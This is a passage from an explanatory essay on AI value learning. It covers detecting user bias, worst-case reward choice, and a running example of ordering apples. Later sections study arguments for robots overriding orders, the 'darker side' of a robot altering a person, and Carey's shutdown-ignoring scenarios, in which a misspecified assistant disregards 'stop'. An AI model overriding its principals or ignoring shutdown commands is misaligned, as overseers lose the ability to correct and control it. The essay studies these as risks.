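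In one simulation, users initially estimated an option's success rate at 83% on average. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's estimate fell to 23%, while a user who perceived all 16 as successes raised their estimate to 95%. The next choice could then identify the type of user about 95% of the time. The number of failures needed for a guarantee was much larger, at 260. A gentler version, which intervened only when users chose the option themselves, took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced only 9.6 failures on average.

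The test works because the bias grows with confidence. The bias was also extreme in this simulation, where the biased user initially had about one chance in 3,600 of noticing a failure. The method still worked for considerably weaker biases. However, it can't detect a static bias that makes the user miss some successes but never mistake a failure for a success, because she perceives every forced failure correctly and reacts just as an unbiased user would.

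The model also assumes that every user wants successes. A woman who returns to a café after 16 bad lunches may be biased, or she may go back because she likes the waiter. Biechy and colleagues say their model leaves out habits, changing goals and strategic behaviour, among other things, and they haven't tested people. They say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Safe tests would need the user's consent, low stakes and evidence the user can verify.

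### A decision that depends on one percentage point

An assistant may have to act when no such test is available. Take the three accounts of the woman who picks apples on 70% of mornings, and suppose the assistant can order apples for her in bulk. Not ordering is worth 0.

| Account | Value of a bulk order | One designer's prior | Another designer's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes apples | +1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
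| She dislikes them and chooses perversely | −50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| She is indifferent | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Expected value of ordering | | −0.10 | +0.41 |

The assistant with the first prior doesn't order, and the assistant with the second does. The designers' priors differ by one percentage point, and observing more mornings won't bring the two assistants closer together. If indifference stays at 8%, the decision changes when the probability of the perverse account reaches about 1.8%. People can't usually judge such small probabilities well enough to say whether 1% or 2% is right.

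The designer can make the decision less sensitive to the prior by changing what the assistant can do. If the shop accepts returns, so that she loses 5 instead of 50 on an unwanted order, ordering has a positive expected value as long as the probability of the perverse account is below 15%. Both designers' assistants would then order. A smaller order wouldn't make the decision less sensitive if it shrank the gain and the loss in the same proportion, though she would lose less from a wrong choice.

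### Choosing for the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli do not use a prior. They point out that most reward-learning algorithms pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. They propose that the algorithm instead choose the decision whose worst-case loss over all rewards in the set is smallest.

In one example, an agent drives along a road, passing balls, squares and triangles that are worth unknown amounts to a person, and must estimate how much she prefers one way of driving to another. The true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback from her narrow the answer only to between −0.62 and 1.02, so they don't show which way she prefers. The method's estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be off by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary choice among the rewards that fit the feedback could be off by as much as 1.64.

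The method also reports the worst possible loss, here 0.82, so a designer can tell when the feedback is inadequate. Lazzati and Metelli accept that some problems have no solution that is good enough in the worst case. The designer then has to collect more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee.

The apples example shows this caution most clearly. Not ordering loses at most 1, if the woman likes apples. Ordering can lose 50, so the assistant doesn't order. If it can choose at random, its best plan is to order with probability 1/51, which limits the worst expected loss to about 0.98.

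The assistant would make the same choice no matter how unlikely the perverse account was. Suppose it serves 1,000 households, of which 999 like apples and one dislikes them and chooses perversely. Ordering apples for everyone would be worth 999 − 50 = 949 in total, while the cautious plan is worth about 19 on average.

Choosing for the worst case can also sacrifice very little reward. Suppose that under one compatible reward apples are worth 1 and pears 0, while under another apples are worth 0.95 and pears 1. The best fruit differs between the two, but an assistant that buys apples loses at most 0.05. The loss is large only when every option is much worse than the best one under some compatible reward.

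Lazzati and Metelli note that other researchers have used risk measures as a compromise between averages and worst cases. CVaR, the risk measure from the earlier tram example, averages over the worst fraction α of possibilities. An assistant that uses CVaR with the second designer's prior orders only if α is above 0.59. However, this approach requires a prior again, and the designer must also choose α.

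The worst-case method doesn't need a prior over rewards, but it does need a human model, because the feasible set comes from an assumption about how feedback relates to reward, such as that the person is optimal or that she loses no more than a known amount. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set. The assistant simply orders apples if the designer leaves out the perverse account, but if the designer allows every human model, the best choice between two fruits is a coin toss, as the last section showed.

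### Should the assistant obey?

The assistant could let the woman decide. However, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if she isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences from her orders and acts on those preferences can always do better than one that follows the orders.

For example, suppose the train is better for her than the bus by 1, and she asks for the train 73% of the time. An obedient robot books the bus on the other 27% of days, while a robot that has worked out her preference books the train every day.

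The advantage can disappear if the robot's model is wrong. Suppose a friend of hers takes the bus on Thursdays, which makes the bus better for her by 3, but the robot's model doesn't include friends. By the Boltzmann formula, she asks for the bus on about 95% of Thursdays, and the robot treats these requests as mistakes. Over a five-day week, she loses 3 if the robot overrides her, all of it on Thursday, but only 1.2 on average if it obeys, because she still sometimes asks for the worse option.

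Milli and colleagues found that a robot performs worse when it is wrong about which features a person cares about or how rational that person is. They also looked at how a robot might start to detect such errors. They suggest that robots should decide when to follow orders but err on the side of obedience.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe what they call the darker side of the argument for disobedience. Suppose a person's mistakes leave her with a reward of 30 out of a possible 40, and a robot can alter her so that she pursues her real reward function flawlessly. The robot gains 10 by altering her, even if its model of her is completely correct. They point out that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. A designer who thinks these matter has to include them in the reward or forbid the robot to alter her.

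CIRL seems to offer some protection, because a robot that is unsure what a person wants can treat "stop" as information. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that this protection fails if the robot's model contains certain errors. The robot has a reason to obey a shutdown command only if its model treats the command as evidence about which actions are valuable. Carey gives scenarios in which the programmers remove that reason by misspecifying the possible reward functions.

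The apple order shows how this can happen. Suppose the assistant has the second designer's prior and is about to order when the woman says "stop". If it assumes that a person who dislikes apples says "stop" 95% of the time and anyone else 5% of the time, the expected value of the order drops from +0.41 to about −7.3, and it stops. But the only person in its prior who dislikes apples also chooses perversely, so would let a bad order go ahead. If the assistant uses this model to interpret "stop", it treats the word as a slip of the tongue that is equally likely under every account of her. The expected value stays at +0.41, and the assistant places the order.

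A mistake about rewards can have the same effect. If the designers overlook allergies and assume that a bulk order is always worth between 0.1 and 1, then any belief the assistant can form about its worth gives the order a positive value, so nothing she says can change the assistant's decision.

Carey concludes that it is important to look for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified module works correctly. The rest of the system, including its prior and reward function, could then contain errors without affecting shutdown. Carey also describes difficulties with simple ways of getting such guarantees from a value-learning machine. A rule that always obeys "stop" is itself a normative assumption, since it gives the woman's command priority over whatever the assistant has inferred about her. If she stops a good order by mistake, the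 loss is usually small and she can place the order again.

### Learning only small preferences

Some people who work on IRL reply that it was only ever meant to learn short-term, practical preferences, not everything a person values. On this view, people would keep making the larger decisions with help from their assistants. Christiano's more favourable view of goal inference in narrow tasks is similar.

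Rawat and Rust describe what is, to the best of their knowledge, the largest published application of IRL. Researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, covering how travellers trade off things like traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

The apple calculation supports this reply. If the worst result of a wrong guess is a wasted bag of apples, valued at −0.5, the assistant should buy the bag unless the perverse account has a probability above 61%, which no sensible designer would give it. When mistakes do little harm and the person can correct them, it matters much less that the evidence can't settle which account is true.

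But small preferences can still be ambiguous. A driver who always takes the main road may like it, or may never have heard of the quicker back road. An assistant's small decisions also add up. If it chooses what a woman reads, what she eats and whose messages she sees first, it could have a large effect on her life.

Critics also worry that assistants will help people most with activities we understand mathematically, such as calculation and finding proofs, and least with working out what they value. People would then gain great power before they knew what they wanted to do with it. One answer is that this is a separate problem that designers of assistants needn't solve first. Another is that people have preferences about how to think through difficult questions, and an assistant could learn those too. But it would have to learn them from behaviour, which can be ambiguous. For example, someone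 who changes her mind after a long argument may have been persuaded or may just be tired.
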